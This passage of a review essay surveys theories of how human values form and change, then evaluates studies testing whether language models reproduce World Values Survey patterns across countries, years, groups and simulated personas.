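The fourth premise is weaker, because the circle could also come from the meaning of the questions. Wanting excitement and wanting to be safe are opposites in ordinary language, and a model can treat them as opposites without any information about survey respondents. *Statistics is not measurement* warns that the meanings built into psychological scales and language models can hide the difference between finding a statistical pattern and measuring something. The meaning of the questions may also explain part of the circle in human data, since people read the same sentences.

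In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out memorisation by giving GPT-4o personas a newly written scale as well as an established one. The personas answered both with reasonable consistency, and the researchers concluded that the model has implicit theories of how people with particular characteristics would respond. The new scale makes it unlikely that the model was repeating published results, but the consistency could still come from the meaning of the questions, since the new ones are also ordinary sentences. Researchers could test this by finding pairs of values whose correlation in people differs from what their wording suggests, and checking whether the model follows the human correlation or the wording.

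The evidence supports the modest conclusion that several models can infer roughly what else a person is likely to value from one thing that person values. That falls short of simulating a population, because with value prompts the researchers supply the differences between people. They decide that the population contains ten types, each with one dominant value, and the model infers each type's other values.

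Matching the circle is also weak evidence that a model can simulate cultural differences. The circle is much the same in most countries, so a model could give simulated Thais, Nigerians and Swedes an identical circle and match all three fairly well. A harder test would be whether the model reproduces how a particular country departs from the general pattern. None of these studies includes such a test, because they compare their simulated populations with pooled or borrowed human data.

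Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. They used 193 WVS questions and ten groups, four of them geographic: Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people in the Middle East. One simulation used persona prompts with Microsoft's phi-3, and the other used OpinionGPT, a set of models trained on what members of each group had written on Reddit. For every pair of questions, they calculated whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other.

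OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompts to the real distributions of answers but was slightly further from the real correlations. Neither method matched the human pattern of correlations. But each correlation was calculated from only ten group averages, and it describes how groups differ rather than how values go together within a person. Phi-3 is also a small model from 2024. These studies therefore don't test whether a current model can reproduce one country's value structure as distinct from another's.

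## Theories of how values form, and what each predicts

When surveys find that a country has become more tolerant, its people may have changed their minds, or younger people with different views may have replaced older people who died. Theories of value formation disagree about which of these matters more, at what ages people are open to change, and what changes their values. The theories are mostly verbal, but each implies a small model with a state, inputs that change it, and some parameters that all cultures share.

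### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, whatever the year. A period effect changes people of every age at about the same time, as a recession might. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

Suppose a population has three cohorts of equal size. In the oldest, 10 per cent of people hold some value, in the middle one 20 per cent, and in the youngest 30 per cent, so the average is 20 per cent. The oldest cohort dies, and a new one grows up in which 40 per cent hold the value. The cohorts now stand at 20, 30 and 40 per cent, so the average has risen to 30 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

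More generally, if newcomers replace a share s of the population, the average changes by

Δ = s · (v_new − v_old) + (1 − s) · d

v_new is the percentage of newcomers who hold the value, v_old is the percentage among the people they replace, and d is the average change among everyone else. In the example, s is one third and d is zero, so Δ is 30 / 3, or 10.

The first survey would look the same if people lost the value as they aged. In that case the middle cohort would fall from 20 to 10 per cent and the youngest from 30 to 20. Newcomers would start at 30, and the average would stay at 20. A second survey of the same cohorts can distinguish this effect of ageing from replacement.

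Repeated surveys can't fully separate the effects of ageing, changing times and birth cohort, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year. If the share of a cohort holding a value stays at 30 per cent for decades, its members' values may be stable, or ageing may lower the share exactly as fast as changing times raise it. To tell which is true, researchers need evidence beyond one society's surveys, such as whether young and old also differ in places where living conditions have barely changed.

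### Security while growing up

The best-known cohort theory is Inglehart's. *The Silent Revolution in Europe* (1971) suggested that young people in rich countries were acquiring different priorities from their parents. Inglehart used "materialists" for people who put economic and physical security first, and "post-materialists" for those who put self-expression first. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) sets out the theory's two hypotheses and reviews how they fared.

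Under the scarcity hypothesis, people give priority to their most pressing needs. Nearly everyone wants freedom, but those who can't count on food and safety put these first. Under the socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values largely reflect the conditions of their pre-adult years and change little afterwards. For people born in year c and surveyed in year t, the two together amount to

V(c, t) = a + b · S(c) + g · E(t)

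V is the strength of post-materialist values, S(c) is how secure the cohort felt while growing up, and E(t) is how far current economic conditions are above or below normal. Both b and g are positive. In a recession E is negative, so every cohort becomes more materialist, but the effect ends when the economy recovers. The order of needs and the age at which values settle are the same everywhere, while S varies between societies. A welfare state can make people feel secure at a given income, so S isn't simply income. The model also implies that the first secure cohort enters the electorate 15 or 20 years after prosperity begins.

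Surveys of six West European countries in 1970 found the expected age gap. Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists among those under 25. Inglehart followed the cohorts until 2006. Their values fluctuated with inflation in the short term, but no cohort became more materialist over the whole period, and most ended slightly more post-materialist. Across these countries, materialists were four times as numerous as post-materialists in the early 1970s but slightly outnumbered by 2006.

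A birth cohort's values could appear stable over time because a period effect cancelled an age effect. But in poor societies where the economy had grown little for five decades, young and old held similar values. If ageing itself made people materialist, older people there should also have been more materialist than the young.

Replacement also slows when conditions stop improving. If every later cohort in the earlier example also arrives at 40 per cent, the average rises from 30 to 36.7, then to 40, and stays there. Something similar happened in Western Europe, where people born between 1966 and 1985 were no more post-materialist than those born in the decade before them. Inglehart attributes this to youth unemployment, rising inequality and welfare cuts. This explanation fits the theory, but he offered it after seeing the result.

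The main objection is that childhood security may not cause the gap. Duch and Taylor (1993), in *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition*, found that economic security at the time people matured had no significant effect on their later values, but the economy at the time of the interview did. Younger cohorts scored higher because they had more education. In the model, b would then be zero and a term for schooling would replace it. The effects of education and security are hard to separate, since both increased after the Second World War.

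Another objection is to the claim that adults' values barely change. In *El cambio de valores intracohorte en Europa occidental*, Tormos applied time-series methods to each generation and found that adults kept learning post-materialist values as Europe grew richer. On this account, the period effect is a lasting trend rather than a series of temporary swings.

Attitudes to homosexuality also changed too fast for generational replacement alone to explain. Inglehart reports that 44 per cent of people in five West European countries said in 1981 that homosexuality was never justifiable, compared with 21 per cent in 2006. Among 18- to 24-year-olds in 1981, the figure was 34 per cent. If half of the adults in 2006 had already been adults in 1981, and all of them were as tolerant as the youngest group had been then, they would account for 17 of the 21 points, and only 8 per cent of the younger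 half could have given the same answer. Most of the older half had started out less tolerant than that, so if nobody had changed their mind, the younger half's figure would have to be even lower. Many people probably did change their minds, and Inglehart accepts that replacement wasn't the only cause.

Welzel's later version of the theory, in *Freedom Rising* (2013), leaves more room for such changes. In it, people come to value freedoms as they gain the material resources, education and connections with others that let them use those freedoms. He calls the resulting outlook emancipative values. People can gain these means during adulthood, so a rise within a cohort is no longer an anomaly. The theory is also harder to distinguish from the rival explanation that Duch and Taylor favour, because it now includes education as a cause of these values.

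Welzel also expects these values to lead to wider rights. Inglehart reports that he and Welzel found a strong correlation (0.85) between a society's emphasis on self-expression and actual gender equality in political and social life. The correlation doesn't show which came first.

### From middle childhood to adolescence

Inglehart's model treats the years before adulthood as a single input. Researchers who use Schwartz's circle of values have studied how values develop during those years. *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence* (Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of children aged 5 to 14. For younger children, researchers mostly replaced the usual questionnaire with pictures of someone acting on a value.

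The state in this case is a list of ten priorities for each child. Let z be how much importance a child gives to one value compared with other children of the same age, measured in standard deviations. Then

z(t + 1) = r(age) · z(t) + u(t)

where r is the correlation between the two dates and u stands for new influences. The circle limits u, because an experience that raises one value tends to lower the opposite one. All cultures share the circle and the tendency of r to rise with age. They differ in the average importance that children give to each value.

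Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues found good support for the circle. The four broad groups of values appeared in every sample tested. All ten values were distinct and in the predicted order in only 43.5 per cent of the studies that tested the full model. But misplaced values were usually next to their predicted position, and none appeared in the opposite region.

Self-transcendence (concern for others) was the top-ranked value in 28 of 34 samples of children aged 12 or younger, while openness to change ranked first in five of the six samples aged 13 or older. Power and achievement usually ranked last in both age groups.

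The correlation r ranged from about 0.18 to 0.49 among the youngest children and from 0.38 to 0.78 among those aged ten and over. Bardi and Goodwin point out in *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011) that such correlations also depend on how reliably a questionnaire measures each value. Young children's values are probably harder to measure reliably, so part of the increase may be an artefact.

The main weakness is the range of children studied. Only 2 per cent of the data came from Africa, and many samples were schoolchildren whom researchers could easily reach. The six adolescent samples came only from Estonia, Israel, Italy and Poland. Most of the studies (84 per cent) also surveyed children only once. Researchers tended to give adolescents the written questionnaire, so the change in method may have contributed to the shift in priorities.

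In the genetic studies covered by the review, genes explained on average 23 to 42 per cent of the differences in children's values, while the environment that family members share explained at most 8 per cent. Most of the rest came from experiences that members of the same family don't share, such as having different friends. Upbringing may still contribute to differences between countries. If every family in a country teaches the same value, that teaching creates no differences between the country's children, so a study of those children alone can't detect its effect.

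### Stages of moral judgement

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who built on the work of Jean Piaget, studied how people justify moral decisions. In his best-known dilemma, a man's wife is dying and he can't afford the drug that would save her. Kohlberg asked whether the man should steal it, but scored the reasons people gave and not their verdicts. He distinguished six stages at three levels:

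- **Pre-conventional.** People reason from punishment (stage 1), then from what they can get in exchange (stage 2).
- **Conventional.** They reason from the approval of those close to them (stage 3), then from law and social order (stage 4).
- **Post-conventional.** They reason from a social contract that people could agree to change (stage 5), then from universal principles that may override the law (stage 6).

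The state is therefore a number n from 1 to 6, and the only permitted change is from n to n + 1. If h is the probability of moving up in a given year,

P(n → n + 1) = h(n, experience, culture)

and the probability of skipping a stage or going back is zero. All cultures share the order. They may differ in h, and so in the age at which people reach a stage and the highest stage they reach. The order isn't a biological timetable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, Piaget and Kohlberg thought that children learn by trial and error in dealing with others, and that only certain ways of thinking work well enough to survive the process.

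Kohlberg first developed the stages with white American boys, so evidence from elsewhere is important. John Snarey's 1985 review covered studies from 27 countries, and John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed newer ones in 2007. A psychology textbook, Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg’s Theory*, cites both reviews as support for the theory and concludes that people go through the stages in the same order but at different rates. *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory* (Boyes and Walker, 1988) also concludes that the criteria for a strict sequence of stages hold across cultures.

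The top level is less well supported. Snarey found little or no post-conventional reasoning in traditional village societies. This may mean that h is close to zero there, or that the scale measures closeness to one culture's ideal rather than maturity, since it ranks individual principles above tradition and law. Philosophers raised a similar complaint when Kohlberg's results seemed to vindicate Kant's ethics over its rivals.

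A deeper objection is that the stages, which are based on justice and rights, may leave out much of morality. Haidt (1993) gave people stories about offensive acts that harm nobody, such as a family eating its dog after a car has killed it. Students at elite universities treated the acts as matters of convention or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them morally, and their emotional reactions predicted these judgements better than their beliefs about harm did.

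Later researchers kept parts of Kohlberg's theory. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues replace his stages with schemas, or general patterns of moral thinking, and regard theories like his as most useful for questions about laws, institutions and social roles. Jensen and McKenzie propose separate paths for three kinds of moral reasoning, centred on autonomy, community and divinity. They expect reasoning about autonomy to emerge early in childhood everywhere and then stay fairly stable, though the particular reasons change with age. On this view, describing a person's moral development would take three numbers that can change separately, rather than a single sequence of stages.

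The World Values Survey can't settle these questions because it records whether respondents think euthanasia is justifiable but not why, and two people at the same stage can give opposite answers.

### Families and the medieval Church

Inglehart's theory explains changes over decades. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain differences that took centuries to develop. Joseph Henrich, who coined the term WEIRD with two colleagues, co-wrote the paper.

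Schulz and colleagues argue that the spread of farming favoured intensive kinship, in which people live among relatives, marry cousins and belong to clans. Children who grow up this way learn to conform, obey their elders and favour their own group. During the Middle Ages, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, broke up such families in Europe. It banned marriage between cousins, eventually as far as sixth cousins, ended polygamy, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small nuclear families, and people had to cooperate with strangers. The researchers think this made people more individualistic and more trusting of those they didn't know.

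The state belongs to a population and has two parts, the intensity of its kinship (K) and its degree of individualism and trust in strangers (Y). The input is C, the number of centuries its ancestors spent under the medieval Western Church:

K = k − a · C

Y = y − b · K

Both a and b are positive, and k and y are constants. More centuries under the Church therefore mean weaker kinship and a higher Y. The parameter b is the same for all cultures, because the theory assumes that anyone who grows up with intensive kinship adapts to it. People learn norms in childhood, but the norms change only over many generations.

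Across countries, exposure to the Western Church had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a scale combining 17 measures of individualism, non-conformity and fairness or trust toward strangers. The relationship was weaker for the Eastern Church, whose bans on cousin marriage were never as broad. The difference is useful evidence because the two Churches shared much of their doctrine, although fewer countries had been under the Eastern one. Weaker kinship went with more individualism and trust in 33 of 34 correlations, 29 of them statistically significant.

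National correlations can mislead, because countries with a long history under the Western Church also share much else, including wealth and laws. Schulz and colleagues therefore compared regions within European countries, and adult children of immigrants living in the same country. Children whose parents came from places with longer exposure to the Church or weaker kinship tended to be more individualistic and less conforming. Current national institutions can't easily explain this, since the people compared lived under the same ones. But parents pass on many things besides norms about kinship, and Schulz and colleagues concede that the causal links are difficult to establish beyond doubt without a decisive natural experiment.

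Evidence from rich societies where cousin marriage is still common would help distinguish this theory from Inglehart's. If young people there grow up feeling secure, the scarcity hypothesis predicts that they will value self-expression more than their grandparents do. The kinship theory predicts that they will remain comparatively conformist until family life changes.

### Changes of mind in adulthood

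Bardi and Goodwin start from the individual and ask how an adult's values can change at all. People remember what fits their values, reinterpret what doesn't, and seldom examine them, so stability is the default. Change can happen automatically, when something in the environment brings a value to mind without the person noticing, or with effort, when the person stops to reconsider it. Either way the effect usually fades unless similar experiences follow. In symbols, the importance that a person gives to a value at a given moment is

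V(t) = B(t) + e(t)

B(t + 1) = B(t) + η · e(t)

B is the person's usual level, e is the temporary effect of the latest experience, and η is the small fraction of that effect that lasts. If an experience temporarily raises a value by 5 points and η is 0.02, one such experience raises the usual level by 0.1 points, and a hundred raise it by 10. Moving to a new country could have this cumulative effect because the same cues recur every day. A single event can also have a lasting effect if it prompts enough thought, which amounts to a much larger η.

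Bardi and Goodwin list five things that can start a change in values: cues that prime a value, adaptation to new circumstances, identification with a new group, the wish to be consistent, and direct persuasion. They expect priming and adaptation to work in much the same way in all cultures. They expect identification to matter less in individualistic cultures, consistency to matter less in collectivistic ones, and persuasion to work better where people defer to authority.

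People usually adapt by caring less about goals they can't pursue, but they value security more when they lack it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Finnish students rated security higher and stimulation lower than comparable students had before. This looks like the effect the scarcity hypothesis describes, but it appeared in people who weren't attacked themselves and in much less than a generation. Inglehart expects values to recover when danger passes, whereas Bardi and Goodwin allow that repeated threats may change adults' values permanently.

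Work can also change adults' values. Employees whose jobs required them to direct themselves valued self-direction more ten years later. In a two-year study of Australians, people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and this mattered more than their age. That finding is hard to reconcile with theories in which values are fixed by adulthood, though people with less stable values may also cause more of the upheaval in their own lives.

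Much of the other evidence is weaker. Most studies of value change, including the Finnish one, compared similar groups at different dates rather than following the same people. The priming experiments compared people who saw different cues, so they can't show how much any one person changed. The model is also so broad, with two routes, five causes and no stated value for η, that it can fit almost any change after the fact.

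### Where the predictions differ

| Pattern | What the theories predict | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Age effects | Research on Schwartz's values: priorities shift in early adolescence and then become steadier. Socialisation hypothesis: little change in adulthood. Adult-change model: age matters mainly through events such as a new job or parenthood. | Murcia-Álvarez and colleagues: openness to change replaces concern for others as the top priority at about 13, but the adolescent samples are few. Bardi and Goodwin: life events predicted adults' value change better than age did. |
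| Cohort effects | Scarcity and socialisation: lasting gaps between generations where security has risen, and none where it hasn't. Education as the rival cause: the gaps follow schooling. | Inglehart: lasting gaps in Western Europe that had shrunk by more than half by 2006, and little gap in poor countries without growth. Duch and Taylor: education explains the gap. |
| Period effects | Inglehart's theory: temporary swings. Welzel's version and the adult-change model: lasting shifts are possible at any age. | Inglehart: cohorts recovered after bouts of inflation. Tormos: a steady trend within cohorts. |
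| Reversals after hardship | Scarcity and socialisation: a short crisis has a passing effect, while a long decline marks those who grow up in it. Adult-change model: security values rise quickly and stay high if threats recur. Kinship theory: little change unless family institutions change. | Bardi and Goodwin: security values rose after terrorist attacks. Inglehart: the rise between cohorts stopped when security stopped improving. |
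| Order of stages | Kohlberg: one order everywhere, with no skipping or going back. Jensen and McKenzie: three kinds of reasoning, each with its own path. | Reviews by Snarey and by Gibbs and colleagues support the order. Speed varies, and the highest level is rare or absent in some societies. |
| Persistence after migration | Kinship theory: immigrants' children keep some of the psychology of their parents' homeland. Scarcity and socialisation: their values depend on how secure they felt growing up. | Schulz and colleagues: the parents' origins predict individualism and trust among people living in the same country. |

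## Whether models reproduce change in values over time and over a life

A simulation could reproduce changes in the values of a whole society, of a birth cohort as it ages, or of one person. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Most of the evidence concerns whole societies.

### A country's position and its path

Daryani and colleagues tested whether models can reproduce how societies have moved on the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used Waves 4 to 7 of the WVS, from about 1999 to 2023, and the 40 countries that took part in Wave 7 and at least two earlier waves. The data covered 134 country-waves (one country in one wave), with four waves for 14 countries and three for the other 26.

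They asked four models from 2026 for verbalised distributions on the map's ten indicators and averaged ten replies to each prompt. One prompt described only "a population of adults", another named the country, and a third named the country and the year of a particular survey. They placed the answers on the map using plain averages of the standardised indicators rather than principal components, so their distances aren't comparable with those of Tao and colleagues.

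| Model | Distance from latest survey | Years behind latest survey | Countries where the latest wave fits best | Share of real movement captured | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 57% | 56% | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 36% | 45% | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 42% | 58% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 57% | 68% | 0.003 |

The first column shows snapshot alignment when the prompt named the country but no year. When the prompt didn't name a country, the models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the surveyed positions, so naming the country removed well over half of the error. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors. A shortage of training text doesn't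 easily explain these large errors, because most of these countries' languages are common on the web.

To find out which period the models' answers reflect, Daryani and colleagues matched each answer that named no year to the closest survey wave. For 36 countries whose values had clearly moved, the closest wave was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. But the measure can only show a lag, because there is no later wave for an answer to match. If a model's answers contained no information about time, the latest wave would still be closest for about 30 per cent of these countries by chance. The actual share was 36 per cent for Claude, which is hardly above chance, and 57 per cent for Gemini and Qwen. The lag may therefore partly reflect errors in placing the countries rather than an outdated picture of them. When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over all 36 countries,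 the latest wave fitted every model best.

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt changed the average error by less than 0.01 for every model. This is a weak test of whether models respond to dates, since a prompt with no year already suggests the present.

The models reproduced changes in values less well than values at a single point in time. When the prompts named each survey year, the models moved most countries in roughly the right direction. The angle between the simulated and real movement was under 90° for 83 to 92 per cent of countries, and under 45° for 50 to 69 per cent. But in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the simulated movement covered a median of only 45 to 68 per cent of the real distance. The models also overstated movement in the four most stable countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and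 Cyprus), although four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Why the general direction is not enough

Nearly every country in the sample moved toward secular and self-expression values. A model could therefore get the direction right by predicting that all societies modernise, without any information about a particular country's history. Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to check whether the models also reproduced the timing of each country's changes.

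The test treats each path as a series of steps from one survey to the next. It compares a simulated step a with the real step b over the same years by taking the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| · |b|)

The subscripts refer to the two axes of the map, and |a| is the length of step a. The cosine is 1 when both steps point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

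Suppose a country moves 0.2 units toward self-expression between 2005 and 2012, then 0.2 units toward secular values between 2012 and 2018, and two models both place it correctly in 2005. Model A makes the same two moves at half the length, so it reproduces the order of the changes but covers only half the distance. Model B moves the country 0.1 units on each axis in both periods, so it reaches the correct final position but doesn't reproduce the order in which the changes happened.

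Model A's steps have a cosine of 1 with the real ones, and model B's have a cosine of 0.71. If each model's steps are swapped, so that its 2005–2012 step is compared with the country's change in 2012–2018, model A's cosine falls to 0 and model B's stays at 0.71. The timing signal is the average cosine in the right order minus the average after shuffling, so it is positive for model A and zero for model B.

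Among the real models, Gemini had a clear timing signal and Claude's was barely distinguishable from zero. GPT's and Qwen's were not significant, even though Qwen had moved countries the furthest. The signals were stronger in the 14 countries with four surveys, which have more steps to shuffle, and GPT's also became significant there. Only Gemini's signal remained significant when Daryani and colleagues excluded nine countries with missing indicators.

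The test can't detect changes in speed, because a cosine ignores the length of the steps. If a country moved in a straight line, quickly at first and then slowly, even a perfect simulation would have a timing signal of zero. A weak signal therefore shows that a model missed changes of direction, but not whether it reproduced the timing of changes in speed.

### Countries that turned back

Reversals are a harder test because a model can't reproduce them by assuming steady modernisation. Daryani and colleagues found clear reversals in six countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They checked these against Welzel's separate indices of secular and emancipative values and excluded Vietnam, where only the original measure showed a reversal.

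A model counted as reproducing a reversal if its path turned by at least 120° at the same survey and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. This happened in 4 of 24 cases: GPT for Japan and Indonesia, Claude for Japan, and Gemini for Jordan. Three other cases had a sharp turn but too little movement. For example, Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right survey but covered only 19 per cent of the real distance.

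Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence that the models had learned about these reversals. If every simulated step had pointed in a random direction, a third of the turns, or eight of 24, would have been 120° or more. The steps weren't random, since three of the four models mostly kept going in roughly the same direction. Claude turned sharply in three of the six countries, but that is too few to rule out chance.

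### The same question in two different years

A map position combines several questions, so changes in one can hide changes in another. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared individual questions instead. It paired an older and a newer result for the same question in the same country, using 408 questions from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running cross-national survey. The 10,360 pairs cover 72 countries and surveys from 1985 to 2022. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, predicted the response distribution for both years in each pair.

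The researchers measured change by how far people's answers had moved along the response scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means everyone moved from one end to the other. Moving every respondent one step on a five-point scale would count as 0.25. About a quarter of the pairs changed by 0.03 or less, and only 390 changed by 0.20 or more. For each model, the researchers kept the three quarters of question-country combinations that it predicted best when the prompt named no year, so that they wouldn't mistake poor knowledge of a country for poor knowledge of how answers there had changed.

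Among the remaining pairs with more than a small change, the predictions for both years were closer to the same one of the two survey results in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. This figure somewhat exaggerates the problem. If the share who agree rose from 40 to 50 per cent and a model predicted 55 and 65, it would have the change exactly right, but both predictions would be closer to the later result.

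The size of the predicted change is better evidence. The two predictions were identical in 10 to 56 per cent of these pairs, depending on the model. Even when they differed, the typical predicted change was smaller than the real one, and the models captured a smaller share of larger changes. They predicted the direction of large changes better than their size, which agrees with the results from the map.

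Naming the year in the prompt helped with 20 to 44 per cent of predictions and hurt a similar share. It improved the average prediction for all six models only when the change was very large and the prompt named the older year. Naming the older year is a fairer test than naming the latest one, because the older year requires a different answer.

Results also depended on the topic. When attitudes had changed a lot, the models got the direction right 82 to 94 per cent of the time for questions on family and life priorities, but only about half the time, no better than chance, for democracy and social inequality. This difference fits the suspicion that models rely on a general story of modernisation, since attitudes to family life have mostly become more liberal, while support for democracy can rise or fall with a country's politics. For large changes in the WVS data, the models were accurate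 in both years 35 per cent of the time in Western countries, but only 16 per cent on average in the Middle East, North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. Where opinion was stable, they did about equally well in most regions. A benchmark that used only one year could easily miss this regional gap.

Saha and colleagues suggest that training on sources from different periods might help, but they didn't test this. The strictest version would train a model only on text written before a certain date, so that later attitudes couldn't influence its answers about the past. Such a model would still represent the people who wrote and published at the time, who in many societies were a small educated minority. The surveys in these two studies begin in the 1980s, so researchers couldn't use them to check how well the model simulated earlier generations.

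### Predicting a group's next answer

A model may do better if researchers give it a population's earlier answers instead of relying on what it learned in training. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Static Snapshots*. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income, kept 28 groups from China and 23 from the United States, and recorded each group's most common answer to each question in Waves 5, 6 and 7 of the WVS.

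These groups are defined by respondents' age in each wave, not by birth cohort. The "young" group always covers ages 18 to 44, so a woman who was 40 in 2012 had left it by 2018, and people who had been children in 2012 had joined. A change in the group's answer could come from people changing their minds or from this turnover.

Pi and colleagues trained five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to predict a group's Wave 6 answer from its Wave 5 answer, then had them predict Wave 7 from Wave 6. In another version, the prompt also included a short analysis, written by a language model, of how three major events might have shifted the group's answers. The researchers collected 595 American and 1,107 Chinese events and used text similarity to find the three that best matched the question's category, such as religious values or security.

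The scores below are for questions that appeared in all three waves. They combine exact matches with partial credit for near misses on ten-point scales.

| Model | Country | Group description only, untrained | Trained, with earlier answer | Trained, with earlier answer and events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | China | 59.8 | 71.2 | 81.8 |
| GLM4-9B | China | 53.0 | 63.8 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | China | 46.5 | 53.1 | 77.4 |
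| Qwen3-14B | United States | 52.3 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| GLM4-9B | United States | 54.1 | 76.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | United States | 52.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 |

The largest gain was 30.9 points, for Llama on the Chinese groups. On questions that were new in Wave 6, and therefore absent from the training data, the largest gain was 34.0 points.

These gains are hard to interpret because the prompt contains the group's previous answer. A program that repeated that answer would be right whenever the most common answer hadn't changed, and Pi and colleagues don't report how often that was. Data from Saha and colleagues suggest that it could be most of the time. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 per cent of their pairs with more than a small change and in 91.5 per cent of the stable ones, so predicting no change would be right for about 74 per cent of all their pairs.

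That figure only approximates the baseline for Pi and colleagues' study. Their survey waves were only five or six years apart, which should make answers more stable than in pairs that span decades. But their groups were much smaller than national samples, which makes the most common answer more erratic. If the baseline is anywhere near 74, the best models forecast only slightly better than a program that always predicts no change, and some of the trained models did worse. Scoring only cases where a group's answer changed would show whether a model had learned anything about change.

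Without training, Qwen3-14B scored 67.3 for the Chinese groups when it received only their earlier answers. Adding three matched events raised the score to 72.2, but adding three random events lowered it to 49.6. Relevant events may therefore help, but the model also changed correct predictions in response to events unrelated to the question.

Pi and colleagues conclude that American groups are more sensitive to events than Chinese ones, partly because removing the events lowered the scores for American groups more. But that result describes the models' predictions and doesn't show that events changed Americans' values. Small samples also make the comparison between groups unreliable. The American group whose values appeared to change most, young women with medium education and high incomes, had 7 respondents in Wave 6 and 18 in Wave 7. Replacing a few respondents could have changed the group's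 most common answer.

### Simulated people in conversation

To study change in one person, researchers have to follow the same simulated individual through a series of experiences. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based about 1,200 personas on respondents to Wave 7 of the WVS. Each persona had the respondent's demographic details and a position on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as traditional on one and balanced on the other. The researchers also randomly made some personas more persuasive or more open to other views.

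The personas held about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, including water limits for farmers, the retirement age and the cost of university. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B each ran the simulation. After each conversation, the model summarised what the persona had said and whether it intended to revise its values, and later prompts for that persona included the summary. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged which values each persona had expressed.

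| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Changed later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

These figures use the stricter of two scoring rules, which required a persona with traditional values to sound clearly traditional. The more lenient rule also accepted a balanced position, and it raises the figures in the first column to between 37.1 and 52.5 per cent. The judgements are subjective, and Atif and colleagues treat all the percentages as approximate.

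The low rate of later change doesn't mean that the models preserved people's values well. A persona that always expressed the model's default values instead of its assigned ones would be perfectly stable. We also wouldn't expect real people to change much over an average of six conversations. In Bardi and Goodwin's theory of adult change, an experience has little lasting effect unless similar ones follow. Atif and colleagues say that their simulation doesn't represent how human values change over time.

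The simulated population still ended up very different from the real one. Traditional and survival-oriented personas made up 10.3 per cent of the assigned population, but by the end the judge classified 18.4 per cent of GPT-4o's personas, 37.2 per cent of Gemini's and 39.2 per cent of Gemma's that way. Since few personas changed during the conversations, most of this difference must have been there from the start. This is surprising because models usually lean toward self-expression. The topics may explain it. A persona with balanced values will probably talk about economic security when the subject is unemployment benefits, and the judge may then have classified it as survival-oriented.

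Personas with a persuasive style had about three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values. Removing the demographic details raised the share of personas that expressed their assigned values to 71 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for Gemini, but only to 39 per cent for Gemma. The models may sometimes follow demographic stereotypes instead of the values in the prompt. However, this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over the possible combinations of values, so part of the improvement may come from the different mix of values.

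### Simulated ages

To simulate a ten-year-old convincingly, a model would have to reason and set priorities as ten-year-olds do, which is harder than adding an age to a persona prompt. According to *The Imperfect Learner* (2025), existing methods focus on mature reasoning and may not capture how primary-school pupils think. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) notes a lack of psychometric tests that check whether a simulated person reasons like someone of a given age.

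Researchers have mostly written age differences into the simulation. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes simulated characters from four age groups. Each has a numerical psychological state, which software turns into an inner monologue at the start of every simulated day. Experts chose a different language model for each age group according to how well it played the part. This may produce believable characters, but differences between a simulated child and adult could come from the choice of model.

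*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) uses 23 profiles based on research into the psychologist Robert Kegan's stages of development, and prompts the model to adopt each profile's developmental model and worldview completely. If the answers look typical of a stage, the model has followed a description of it. Such answers are useful for testing whether software can recognise stages, but they aren't evidence that a model given only a person's age and country would reproduce that person's stage.

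### Tests of moral stages

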